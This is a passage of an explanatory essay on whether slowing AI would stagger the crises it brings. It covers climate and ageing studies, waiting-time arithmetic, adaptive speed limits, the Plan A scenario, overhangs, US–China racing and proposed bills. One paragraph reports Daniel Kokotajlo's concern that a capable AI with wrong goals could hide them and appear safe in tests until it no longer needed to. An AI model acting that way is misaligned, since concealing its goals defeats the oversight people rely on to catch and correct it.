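A broadly described cause covers more crises but is usually harder to weaken. Suppose ten crises each threaten the same amount of harm. With the same effort, a campaign could weaken a broad driver of all ten by 1%, or a narrower driver of three of them by 20%. If each driver accounts for all the harm from the crises that depend on it, the first option prevents a tenth of one crisis's harm and the second prevents six tenths. A cause such as "modern civilisation" covers nearly every crisis but is too broad to act on.

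Very broad causes are also hard to test, because they seldom vary enough to allow a comparison. AI capability is easier to assess because it is narrower than capitalism or technological progress and researchers can measure its growth. The size of the largest training runs is narrower still. A government could regulate it directly, but fewer of the challenges depend on it.

### Greenhouse gases and simultaneous hazards

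Greenhouse gases affect many hazards at once, and climate models can simulate a future with more or less of these gases. Mora, Spirandelli and colleagues (2018), in *Broad threat to humanity from cumulative climate hazards intensified by greenhouse gas emissions*, used such projections for eleven hazards, including heatwaves, droughts, floods, fires, storms and rising seas. They scored each hazard on a scale where 1 was its largest projected change by 2095 under high emissions, then added up the scores for each place.

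If emissions keep rising throughout the century, half the world's population will face the equivalent of about three hazards at full strength. With strong cuts, the figure falls to one. On the worst-affected tropical coasts, it falls from six to three. Cutting emissions therefore removes between half and two thirds of the combined hazard, which strongly supports acting on this driver.

But the total hides differences between hazards. Strong emissions cuts may curb some hazards and not others, and warming reduces a few hazards in some places. Under high emissions, for example, the projections show more fire in Australia but less in the southern Sahara. Acting on a driver can still be justified if total harm falls, but people in different places will benefit by different amounts.

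The hazards also tend to intensify in different places, despite their common cause. Changes in rainfall help produce droughts, floods and water shortages, but these hazards often don't change most where rainfall does, because terrain, soil and land use also affect them. Crises with a shared driver can therefore occur in different places, just as they can occur at different times when their thresholds are far apart.

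Much of the problem would remain even with strong emissions cuts. Some of it already existed when the study appeared, because the index counts changes since the 1950s. Mora and colleagues point out that different hazards may need different kinds of adaptation, so a coastal city would still need both flood defences and heatwave plans.

The index is a limited measure of how much cutting emissions would help, because it gives every hazard equal weight and counts two hazards at half strength the same as one at full strength, though the harm they do may differ greatly. It also leaves out the cost of cutting emissions, so it can't show whether cutting them would be cheaper than adapting to each hazard separately.

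### Slower ageing compared with less disease

Ageing raises the risk of heart disease, cancer, stroke and Alzheimer's disease, so researchers have asked whether slowing it would do more good than fighting the diseases one at a time. *Substantial Health and Economic Returns from Delayed Aging* (Goldman, Cutler and colleagues, 2013) compared the two approaches in a simulation of Americans aged 51 and over. The model predicted each person's health, disability and medical spending two years at a time.

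Goldman and colleagues simulated one scenario in which new cases of cancer fell by 25% and another in which new cases of heart disease fell by 25%, with both reductions phased in between 2010 and 2030. In a third, slower ageing reduced deaths and the onset of chronic disease and disability by 1.25% for every year a person had lived beyond 50, also phased in by 2030. They ran each scenario fifty times and averaged the results.

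| Scenario | Remaining life expectancy at age 51 in 2030 | Increase in Americans aged 65 or over in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 35.8 years | – |
| Less heart disease | 36.6 years | 2.0% |
| Less cancer | 36.9 years | 0.8% |
| Slower ageing | 38.0 years | 6.9% |

Slowing ageing added 2.2 years of life, while tackling either disease alone added about one year. The two single-disease gains add up to 1.9 years, so slowing ageing may extend life only slightly more than a programme that tackled both diseases. The difference in health was greater. Slower ageing increased the number of older Americans without disabilities by 15%, while the single-disease scenarios hardly changed it.

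Goldman and colleagues attribute the modest gains from fighting single diseases to *competing risks*. A person who avoids a heart attack at 75 may develop cancer at 78, whereas slower ageing postpones both.

Avoiding one crisis usually doesn't make another more likely, so a country that avoids a bank failure is no more likely to have a flood. Catastrophes that permanently end a civilisation are an exception, because a civilisation that escapes one can still be ended by another. Suppose ten such catastrophes are independent and each has a 10% chance of happening over a century, which makes the total risk 65%. Eliminating one would reduce the total only to 61%, but a measure that halved the chance of each would reduce it to 40%.

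Some of the advantage of slower ageing comes from the assumptions. If the 1.25% reductions add up, the scenario cuts the risk of every disease by 25% at age 70 and by 50% at age 90. It therefore assumes that, for everyone over 70, one treatment works at least as well against every disease as each single-disease programme does against its target. The simulation shows how valuable such a treatment would be, but not whether scientists can develop it.

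Slower ageing reduced medical spending per person, but because more people were alive to claim benefits, it added nearly $420 billion to the deficit in government health and pension programmes in 2060. Goldman and colleagues found that the government could more than cover this cost by raising the eligibility age for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, from 65 to 68, and the normal retirement age for Social Security pensions from 67 to 68. Slowing ageing would then depend on a second remedy that is politically difficult.

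One study valued the benefits of slower ageing at $7.1 trillion over fifty years, counting each additional year of healthy life as worth $100,000. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) valued one extra year of life expectancy at $38 trillion, about twelve times the earlier estimate per year gained. Both studies found that slowing ageing could be worth more than eradicating individual diseases, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on how economists calculate it.

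Goldman and colleagues left out the cost of the research and its chance of success, so their study doesn't test whether anyone can weaken the driver or do it more cheaply. It also assumes, rather than tests, that a treatment that weakens the driver would reduce each disease. *Reframing the epidemiological transition as increasing returns to tackling aging-related diseases* (2026) classifies diseases as ageing-related if their burden increases with age, and warns that this doesn't imply a single biological process of ageing, or one that anybody can change.

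### When treating the effects is not enough

Ageing and social position are both candidates for a common cause of disease. *Aging is not a disease* (2026) describes ageing as the primary driver of many diseases, but adds that income has an important effect on who dies from them. In *Social Conditions as Fundamental Causes of Disease*, Bruce Link and Jo Phelan (1995) argued that social position is a fundamental cause of disease, meaning that it determines access to resources such as money, knowledge, power and social connections, which help people avoid many diseases in many different ways.

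A fundamental cause can outlast the mechanisms through which it works. In 1964 the sociologist Charles Kadushin argued that poorer Americans were no longer more likely to develop disease, because sanitation and immunisation had removed most of the known reasons for the difference. But the gap persisted, and for some diseases it grew. Before the 1960s there was no evidence that poorer people smoked more. As the dangers became known, better-off people were more likely to quit or never start, and smoking became a new link between poverty and disease.

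Link and Phelan conclude that policymakers should act on the fundamental cause directly, and that a modest effect on many diseases may matter more than a strong effect on one. Their theory applies only when diseases, risks or treatments keep changing. If none of these changed, blocking each mechanism in turn would eventually break the connection between the cause and disease.

Because AI is changing quickly, the theory suggests a reason to doubt separate remedies for the challenges it brings. A safeguard that works well against one kind of misuse may offer no protection against another that only later models make possible. If new mechanisms keep appearing, separate responses will take more and more resources, which strengthens the case for acting on the driver instead.

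However, Link and Phelan are explaining the health gap between rich and poor, which can persist while total harm falls. They acknowledge that medical advances and public health measures dramatically reduced diphtheria, measles, typhoid and tuberculosis. Those measures did so without removing social inequality, so separate remedies can be worthwhile even if they never remove the influence of the underlying cause.

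If the theory is right that resources protect people by helping them avoid or treat disease, social position should matter less for deaths that medicine can do little to prevent. Phelan, Link and colleagues (2004), in *"Fundamental Causes" of Social Inequalities in Mortality*, followed 370,930 Americans for nine years and found this pattern. The result supports the theory's explanation of how social position affects health, but they observed existing differences between people and didn't change anyone's position.

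A later experiment did change one of the resources, income, by randomly assigning 1,000 low-income American adults to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report in *Does Income Affect Health?* that the larger payments reduced stress and made it easier to afford food, but only briefly. People who received the larger payments used more hospital and dental care, but their physical health didn't improve, either by their own reports or by clinical measurements. For many outcomes, the results were precise enough to rule out even small benefits. An earlier version of the paper suggested that more targeted interventions might do more to reduce health inequality, at least for this population and over this period.

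The trial doesn't refute Link and Phelan's argument, because money is only one of the resources they describe. The participants were also between 21 and 40, an age at which most people have little serious disease to prevent. But the trial shows that even when a factor is strongly associated with many harms, a large change in it can fail to reduce them within three years. When a driver causes harm over decades, people who are already ill may gain more from treatment for their particular disease than from slowing the driver.

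## Whether slowing AI would spread the challenges out

People use "slowing AI" to mean either a *postponement* or a *slowdown*. An example of a postponement is every AI developer stopping work for two years and then resuming at the old speed. The challenges that depend on AI capability would all arrive two years later, just as close together as before. A slowdown is a lower rate of growth, which widens the gaps between challenges. Only a slowdown produces *staggering*, in which the gaps become wide enough for people to deal with one challenge before the next arrives.

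### A queue of five challenges

Suppose that five challenges arrive two doublings of AI capability apart, and that the same decision-makers handle them one at a time, in order of arrival, spending 12 months on each. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, the challenges arrive 7.2 months apart. The second waits 4.8 months for attention, the third 9.6, the fourth 14.4 and the fifth 19.2, a total of 48 months. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what level of capability would trigger each challenge or how long each would take to handle.

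| What changes | Months in which the five challenges arrive | Total waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 7, 14, 22, 29 | 48 months |
| Doubling time is half as long again (5.4 months) | 0, 11, 22, 32, 43 | 12 months |
| Growth rate halves (doubling time of 7.2 months) | 0, 14, 29, 43, 58 | None |
| The third challenge alone comes a year later | 0, 7, 26, 22, 29 | 36 months |
| Two-year pause before the first challenge | 24, 31, 38, 46, 53 | 48 months |
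| Two-year pause just after the first challenge | 0, 31, 38, 46, 53 | 29 months |

A modest slowdown removes most of the waiting because each gap it widens shortens the wait for every later challenge. Delaying only the third challenge helps much less. The decision-makers still work for five years without a break, and whichever challenge comes last still waits 19 months.

A pause before the first challenge doesn't change the total wait unless people use the time to prepare. If preparation cut the time each challenge takes from 12 months to 9, the total wait would fall from 48 months to 18. A pause between challenges does reduce the wait, because it gives decision-makers time to catch up.

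A slowdown can also reduce waiting more than a pause does, with less delay. If the doubling time rose to six months, the challenges would come a year apart and none would have to wait. The last would arrive 19 months later than without the slowdown. The two-year pause before the first challenge delays all five by 24 months and doesn't reduce the waiting.

Assuming evenly spaced thresholds probably overstates the benefit of the slowdown. If the thresholds are scattered at random with the same average spacing, the waiting averages about 57 months at the original growth rate and 29 months at half that rate. Some waiting remains because some challenges still arrive close together by chance.

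A uniform slowdown lengthens every gap by the same proportion, so challenges that depend only on AI capability keep their order. This is a drawback when a danger comes before its remedy. Suppose AI makes a new kind of attack possible and, two doublings later, makes a defence possible. Halving the growth rate would lengthen the dangerous period from 7 months to 14, unless people used the extra time to find another defence. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the possible example of AI that can damage public reasoning arriving before AI that can help society manage the damage. Fixing this would require changing the order in which the technologies arrive.

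### Three ways to slow the steepest phase

The challenges would be most crowded together during an intelligence explosion, when progress would be fastest. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest three ways to slow progress during that phase.

One way to slow AI is for the leading power, such as the United States and its allies, to build a large lead and then use it up by going slowly through the period of fastest change. In the five-challenge example, each month of lead, spread evenly over the four gaps between challenges, cuts the total waiting time by two and a half months. A six-month lead would cut the total from 48 months to 33, and removing the waiting entirely would take a lead of about 19 months.

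MacAskill and Moorhouse think rivals might agree to let the leader stay ahead in return for a share of the power and benefits afterwards. They argue that the leader should be willing to share, because 80% of an enormous fortune is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. But they acknowledge that such a promise would be very hard to make credible.

Another route is regulation that would be sensible anyway, such as requiring companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before release. Whether the tests slow progress or only postpone it depends on what developers do during testing. Suppose each doubling of capability needs a new model, and each model spends three months in testing. If developers build the next model during the tests, every release comes three months later and the gaps stay at 7.2 months. If they have to wait for the results, the doubling time rises from 3.6 months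 to 6.6, the gaps grow to 13.2 months, and no challenge has to wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that such rules would need international agreement, since otherwise they might give an advantage to countries that ignored them.

The third route is to start the intelligence explosion earlier. If developers found better algorithms now, fewer would remain for AI to find when it took over the research. Software would then have less room to improve before a shortage of computing power slowed progress, so the fastest phase would be shorter.

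Suppose software can double in efficiency ten more times before it reaches that limit, and a challenge arrives at every second doubling. If AI makes all ten doublings at a rate of one a month, the challenges arrive two months apart. If each takes 12 months of work and they are handled one at a time, they spend a total of 100 months waiting for work to begin. Now suppose human researchers make the first five doublings before AI takes over, at six months each. The gaps become 12, 7, 2 and 2 months, and the total wait falls to 45 months. The challenges are better spread out even though they all arrive sooner, the first by 20 months and the last by five.

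Spreading the challenges out therefore doesn't always require delay. But faster research now would spread them out only if computing power limits the later phase. Without that limit, it might just bring the whole explosion forward at the same speed. Even if it works, people have less time to prepare for the first challenge.

### A speed limit that responds to evidence

Slowing a technology may be justified even if it poses only one challenge, because people may learn how dangerous it is before they have committed to it. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish two ways of learning. People learn *by doing* when they scale a technology up and see what happens, and *by waiting* when time alone brings new information, for instance about a side effect that takes years to appear. Learning by doing is risky because, in their model, nobody can scale the technology back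 down, whereas learning by waiting delays the benefits.

An example shows why a firm may go too fast. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be good or bad, and scaling it up can't be reversed. At full scale it brings society a benefit of 10 a year if it is good and a harm of 8 a year if it is bad, and after one year everyone finds out which. Over two years, scaling up immediately is worth 2 on average. Waiting a year, and then scaling up only if the technology is good, is worth 5. But a firm that receives all of the benefit and bears only half of the harm values scaling up immediately at 6 and waiting at 5, so it scales up immediately.

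Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. At each point, the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The firm may operate at any scale below the cap at no charge.

The regulator may not know what the firm has learned, or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore judge policies by their worst-case result, and prove that the adaptive speed limit has the best one. If the firm goes up to the cap, society does as well as if the regulator were in control. If the firm stays below the cap, it presumably has a reason for caution. The firm gives less weight to harm than society does, so anything that worries the firm should worry society at least as much, and its restraint is welcome. No policy can guarantee a better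 result, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

Some other policies do equally well in the worst case, but Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that only the speed limit is also *time-consistent* when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. This means that the regulator will never later find another policy that is at least as good in every case and better in some. Time-consistency matters because a firm that expects a rule to change may act now to influence the new one.

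The model supports going slowly, but it doesn't show that a speed limit would stagger challenges. In the two-year example, the best cap is zero in the first year and, if the news is good, full scale in the second, which postpones the jump rather than spreading it out. The model has a single technology and no queue of other problems, so it leaves out any benefit from giving decision-makers time to recover. Koh and Sanguanmoo do extend it to cases where waiting gives people time to reduce the danger, for example by building institutions or developing vaccines.

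The model also has one firm, with no foreign rival to overtake it, and a regulator that can always enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them. They also don't claim that it is time to impose limits. They judge the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because the more powerful systems built since then have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal.

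Learning by doing works less well if the technology can hide its faults. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo warns that a capable AI system with the wrong goals might realise that its goals were wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to. The system would then look safe in tests and everyday use until it failed. Waiting would give researchers time to develop better ways of examining what AI systems are doing, though it wouldn't reveal the problem by itself.

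### The slowed decade in Plan A

Kokotajlo's own proposal describes life during a slowdown in detail. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario describing Plan A, a course of action the group recommends but doesn't predict. The United States and China make a verified agreement to prevent an intelligence explosion, so superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

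Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains its pace in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). From the early 2030s the two countries set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant people. They then use AI at that level to work out how to make more powerful AI safe.

The ceiling limits how capable each AI system can be, but companies can keep making more of them. Kokotajlo explains to 80,000 Hours that AI systems that match human experts are like an extra population of workers that doubles once or twice a year as factories produce chips and robots. In the scenario, the economy is growing at about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033. Governments worry about growth that fast and limit it to about one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs, and a "citizens' dividend"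 supports people who have lost theirs.

Plan A puts much more time between the challenges that depend on frontier capability. Without the agreement, AI would match the top experts in 2030 and become superintelligent the same year. With it, those two events would be around five years apart, so people would face mass unemployment some years before they had to decide whether to trust a superintelligence.

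The challenges that depend on economic growth remain much more crowded. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, so doubling every year fits more than two decades of ordinary growth into each year. Plan A's limit of one doubling a year only doubles the gaps between these challenges compared with two doublings a year. The decision-makers in the five-challenge example could just keep up if one challenge arrived with each doubling, but they would fall behind if two did.

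Some of the changes would be faster still. According to Alexander, the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after allowing for falling prices. Officials would be managing payments that doubled every four months. Alexander also points out that small differences in growth could upset the balance of power. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would increase about ninefold in a decade.

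These growth rates may be too high. *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could double in about a year if it concentrated on reproducing itself. With moderate saving rates, the doubling time would be around two years, and the gaps between growth-driven challenges would be twice as long. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz also thinks the scenario's economic projections are too optimistic, but that the plan would still make sense with much less growth.

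Better advice could also reduce the backlog of challenges by shortening the time each one takes. Kokotajlo notes that humans would still think at their usual speed, but he expects AI assistants to help them keep up to some extent. He still predicts that people would find the period "very bewildering and scary".

Even a much stricter limit on capability wouldn't prevent upheaval. Kokotajlo guesses that if AI progress stopped completely today, people would still find enough new uses for existing models to bring about a transformation comparable to the internet over the next 20 years. That slower pace would leave much wider gaps between challenges than Plan A does.

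Mowshowitz reports that some critics find Plan A too fast and others find it far too slow. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible because he doesn't share its authors' view of what superintelligence could do. Mowshowitz disagrees with people who think superintelligence is a long way off, but accepts that they should oppose Plan A. If they are right, the gaps between the most serious challenges are probably already wide, and a slowdown would bring little benefit relative to its drawbacks.

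### What builds up during a pause

A pause may crowd the challenges closer together when it ends. If a rule holds back AI systems while chips and algorithms keep improving, developers can use all the improvements at once when the rule lapses. This stored-up potential is called an *overhang*.

In the five-challenge example, a two-year pause just after the first challenge cuts the total waiting from 48 months to 29 if nothing builds up during the pause. If everything builds up and takes effect the moment the pause ends, the second, third and fourth challenges all arrive in month 24, and the fifth arrives in month 29, as it would have without the pause. The total waiting then rises from 48 months to 67.

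The size of the overhang depends on what the rule covers. At the growth rates Genewein and colleagues give, two years of better chips alone would add a little over one doubling of effective compute to it, and two years of better algorithms alone would add about three. A rule that slows chip production and research leaves a smaller overhang than one that only limits how developers use the results.

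Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) that Plan A would create a large overhang. The plan halts most software progress around 2030 but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, the explosion would be about 25 times as fast as without the plan if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times as fast if it collapsed in 2040.

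Five challenges spread evenly over a year-long explosion would come three months apart. At 25 times the speed, they would come less than four days apart, and at 600 times the speed, less than four hours apart.

Davidson says banned algorithms would also accumulate. Companies could still research them and would have to publish what they found, so anyone who broke the agreement could use years of ideas almost immediately. More countries and companies could start an explosion. Each would know that a rival could gain a decisive advantage within days, which would tempt it to move first.

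One reply is that more computing power can't speed up everything. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that extra chips won't shorten an experiment that takes a week to give a result. If just 5% of a year-long explosion consisted of steps that nobody could shorten, those steps would take 18 days. With the rest sped up 600-fold, the most extreme figure, the explosion would last about 19 days, not 14 hours. But five challenges in 19 days would still arrive less than five days apart on average, so the reply weakens the objection without answering it.

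Plan A instead proposes making the build-up reversible. If the agreement broke down, each side would destroy the data centres that the other had built since the agreement began, returning computing power to roughly its earlier level. Davidson doubts that governments would go through with this, because they would also have to destroy the factories and robots that could rebuild the data centres, and by then those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. The published algorithms would survive in any case.

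Davidson suggests pausing hardware instead and letting capability rise slowly through better software. Much less would build up, so the pause would be more stable and less dangerous if it collapsed. But AI that improves through extra computing power is probably safer, because developers could run large models that reason in readable text, whereas more efficient models might reason in a form that people can't read. Software advances are also more likely to leak to secret projects.

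Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall but leans towards starting with software, because that makes it easier to change course later. Governments can allow more chip production after holding it back, but they will be reluctant to destroy vast data centres once they have built them. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model also supports restraint because scaling up is hard to undo.

An overhang also limits how long a slowdown should last. Alexander expects any agreement to weaken with time, as nuclear arms treaties have. Inspectors might miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using them could reach an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find. Plan A therefore aims to get the benefit of the slowdown within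 a decade or two.

Whether the overhang makes a slowdown too risky depends mainly on how dangerous AI development would be without it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if an agreement holds and 90% if it collapses after a large build-up. If the chance of catastrophe without an agreement is 60%, the agreement reduces the risk as long as it is less than about 65% likely to collapse. If that chance is only 10%, the agreement must be less than about 6% likely to collapse. Kokotajlo thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI under current conditions, and so can accept a fragile agreement. Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A, but warns that it could greatly increase the danger if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion altogether.

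## Who could slow AI, and what it would cost

Slowing AI can leave more time between challenges only if someone is able to do it, and it is worth doing only if it prevents more harm than it causes. The main objections are that rivalry between companies and countries could prevent a slowdown and that people would have to wait longer for AI's benefits.

### One driver, many hands

The fastest developer sets the pace of AI progress. Suppose several companies are building similar models and the runner-up is three months behind the leader. If the leader stops for good, the runner-up reaches the same point three months later and continues at its own speed. The leader has given up its business to delay progress by three months, and later challenges are as close together as before.

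The leader could instead stay in front and use up its lead gradually. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, finds this relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he adds that it is unclear who is ahead now and that any lead is only a few months. In the queue of five challenges, a three-month lead would cut the total waiting from 48 months to about 40.

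Genewein and colleagues say that most gains in algorithmic efficiency come from many small improvements. This makes rivals harder to hold back than if progress depended on a few secrets. Together with cheaper hardware, these improvements let more developers match today's best models each year. Some developers also release *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

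Slowing the most advanced systems is still easier than containing abilities that AI already has, because few companies can afford the largest training runs and even fewer make the chips. Astral Codex Ten lists Nvidia and Huawei among the designers of AI chips and TSMC, Intel and SMIC among the manufacturers, all of them in the United States, China or places strongly influenced by one of the two. A limit is more likely to work when fewer companies have to obey it. If each company independently has a 95% chance of obeying, a limit that needs twenty developers to obey works 36% of the time, while one that needs only four chip manufacturers works 81% of the time.

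### Whether rivals would keep going

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that enough of them would cooperate. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he calls stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic world slowed down, he expects authoritarian countries would keep going, and he sees no way to enforce a promise to stop.

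Amodei accepts that the challenges will arrive close together, and describes having to deal with so many risks at once as an "intimidating gauntlet". He disagrees with supporters of a slowdown about whether anyone can control the driver.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against this position in *Against racing to AGI*, where they set out its logic as a *prisoner's dilemma*. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to country A and the second is its value to country B. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

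| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B are each better off racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets 2. Each would have got 3 if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a country endangers itself by racing. A race makes it more likely that developers lose control of AI, and a rival that expects to lose might start a war to avoid losing. Rapid advances could also cause one disruption after another until societies can no longer respond, which is the danger of a crisis cluster. They also question whether the winner could dominate everyone else.

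If the added danger of racing lowers the racer's payoff by 1.5, A gets 2.5 by racing alone and 0.5 if both race. Racing is then the better choice for A only if B is more than 50% likely to race. An agreement that each side can check might lower that probability enough to change A's decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think this certainty is implausible and that each country can influence what the other does.

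However, the added danger gives a country a reason to hold back only if its own decision to race creates that danger. If one reckless country is enough to cause a catastrophe that kills everyone, a second adds little to the risk, so a government that is sure its rival will race gains little safety by holding back.

According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of his July interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo thinks slowing American AI companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. He now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules.

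If American companies slowed down alone, how long they stayed ahead would depend on how much Chinese companies rely on American work. Suppose Chinese companies are six months behind and moving at the same speed when American companies slow to half their previous pace. Chinese companies would catch up in a year if none of their progress depended on American work, in 16 months if a quarter of it did, and in four years if three quarters did. The United States could therefore start alone, but it would need an agreement before China caught up.

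Amodei sees one way to slow down slightly without China's consent. Democracies would deny authoritarian countries advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and use the resulting lead of a few years to build AI more carefully. But he says American policymakers have largely rejected even these measures because AI can make so much money. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, notes that the White House called for stronger export controls in July 2025, but that its policy on advanced chips then became less clear.

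### Plan A's agreement and its enforcement

Plan A is meant to let the United States and China cooperate without trusting each other. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and inspectors would use sales records to find most of the other chips. The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of all existing chips. The chips would then go to licensed data centres that both countries could inspect.

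Monitoring devices in the data centres would show whether either country was training a forbidden model. They would take a year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox report that the first set would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Each country would regulate its own companies.

Supporters of Plan A think China might agree to it because China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position, and because it fears social disruption and loss of control. Kokotajlo thinks the United States has its own reasons to hold back, because a president or company with a superintelligence could use it to take over the country, whereas nuclear weapons are of little use in domestic politics. As a precedent for cooperation, he cites the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials worked together constantly even though their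 governments distrusted each other. He and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5% to 20%.

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring may reveal a violation but doesn't give either country a reason to stay in the agreement when its leaders or relative power change. Even with better inspections, the two countries would also have to trust the monitoring devices, the inspectors and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying.

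A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, objects to Plan A's provision for the United States and China to destroy each other's new data centres if their agreement collapses, because this would let either country cripple the other's economy for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if the Chinese economy depended less on AI chips than the American one, China might gain from a conflict in which both countries lost their chips.

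Secret projects are another weakness. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that the plan does nothing to slow research that might find a much more efficient way for AI to learn. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed could do as much after four years as all the chips could at the start. The AI Futures Project's estimate that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion therefore depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. *Additional research for Plan A* reports substantial remaining uncertainty about secret projects and differing intuitions within the team.

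*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes restricting dangerous research as well. Under this treaty, also led by the United States and China, governments would cap the computation used to train a model and track chips to enforce the cap. People could keep using today's AI. The research restrictions would address the problem of better algorithms, but research is much harder to monitor than chips. The treaty would halt dangerous progress until it could continue safely, whereas Plan A's authors, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

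Both are still proposals, and existing cooperation is much more modest. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on the two countries' November 2024 agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, but warns that they disagree about the role of the United Nations and the values AI rules should reflect. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI. This would not commit either country to a slowdown, but it could help them start one faster.

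### Bills in the US Congress

Members of Congress have proposed limits that would not depend on an agreement with China. The news outlet Transformer compares three of these proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The most relevant to a slowdown is the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others.

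This proposal comes closer than the others to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, because regulators could adjust the pace as they learned more. But in early December 2026 it was only a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If capability kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times before then, and the first three of the five challenges in the queue would already have arrived.

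The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is stricter. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it had not become law by early December. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason's main objection is the title of its November article, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

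The same article reports that Casar wants the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. This ban would aim to prevent an intelligence explosion, when challenges would arrive closest together, and would leave most other AI development alone. But American laws can't bind developers in China, so how much such laws slow AI worldwide depends partly on how much Chinese companies rely on American work.

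### Medicines, growth and tools that would come later

A slowdown delays benefits as well as dangers. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day. In the queue of five challenges, the smallest slowdown that leaves no challenge waiting would delay the last one by 19 months, and nearly 100 million people would die in that time. If the delayed AI capabilities would have led to medicines that saved a tenth of them, about ten million people would die because of the slowdown. Slow drug trials wouldn't reduce that number, because the trials would start 19 months later too.

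People would also wait longer to become richer. If AI would eventually double everyone's income, a year's delay would cost each person the equivalent of a year's current income.

A slowdown also delays AI tools that could help people handle the challenges. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument that it would delay even research on making AI safe, because researchers need advanced models to study and to help with the work. If safety progress depended entirely on AI's capabilities, a slowdown would leave AI just as dangerous at each level of capability. If half of safety progress depended on capabilities and half on time, developing AI at half the speed would allow one and a half times as much safety progress by the time AI reached each level.

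Kokotajlo thinks time matters because developers will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, rethink their methods and perhaps redo some training. But he also relies on AI, because he expects that human researchers alone probably wouldn't solve the problem even in a decade.

### Bostrom's estimate of the best time to launch

Bostrom compares the deaths that a delay would cause with the danger it would avert. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. He assumes that if superintelligence goes well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching superintelligence immediately gives people a higher life expectancy than never launching it if the chance that it kills everyone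 is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

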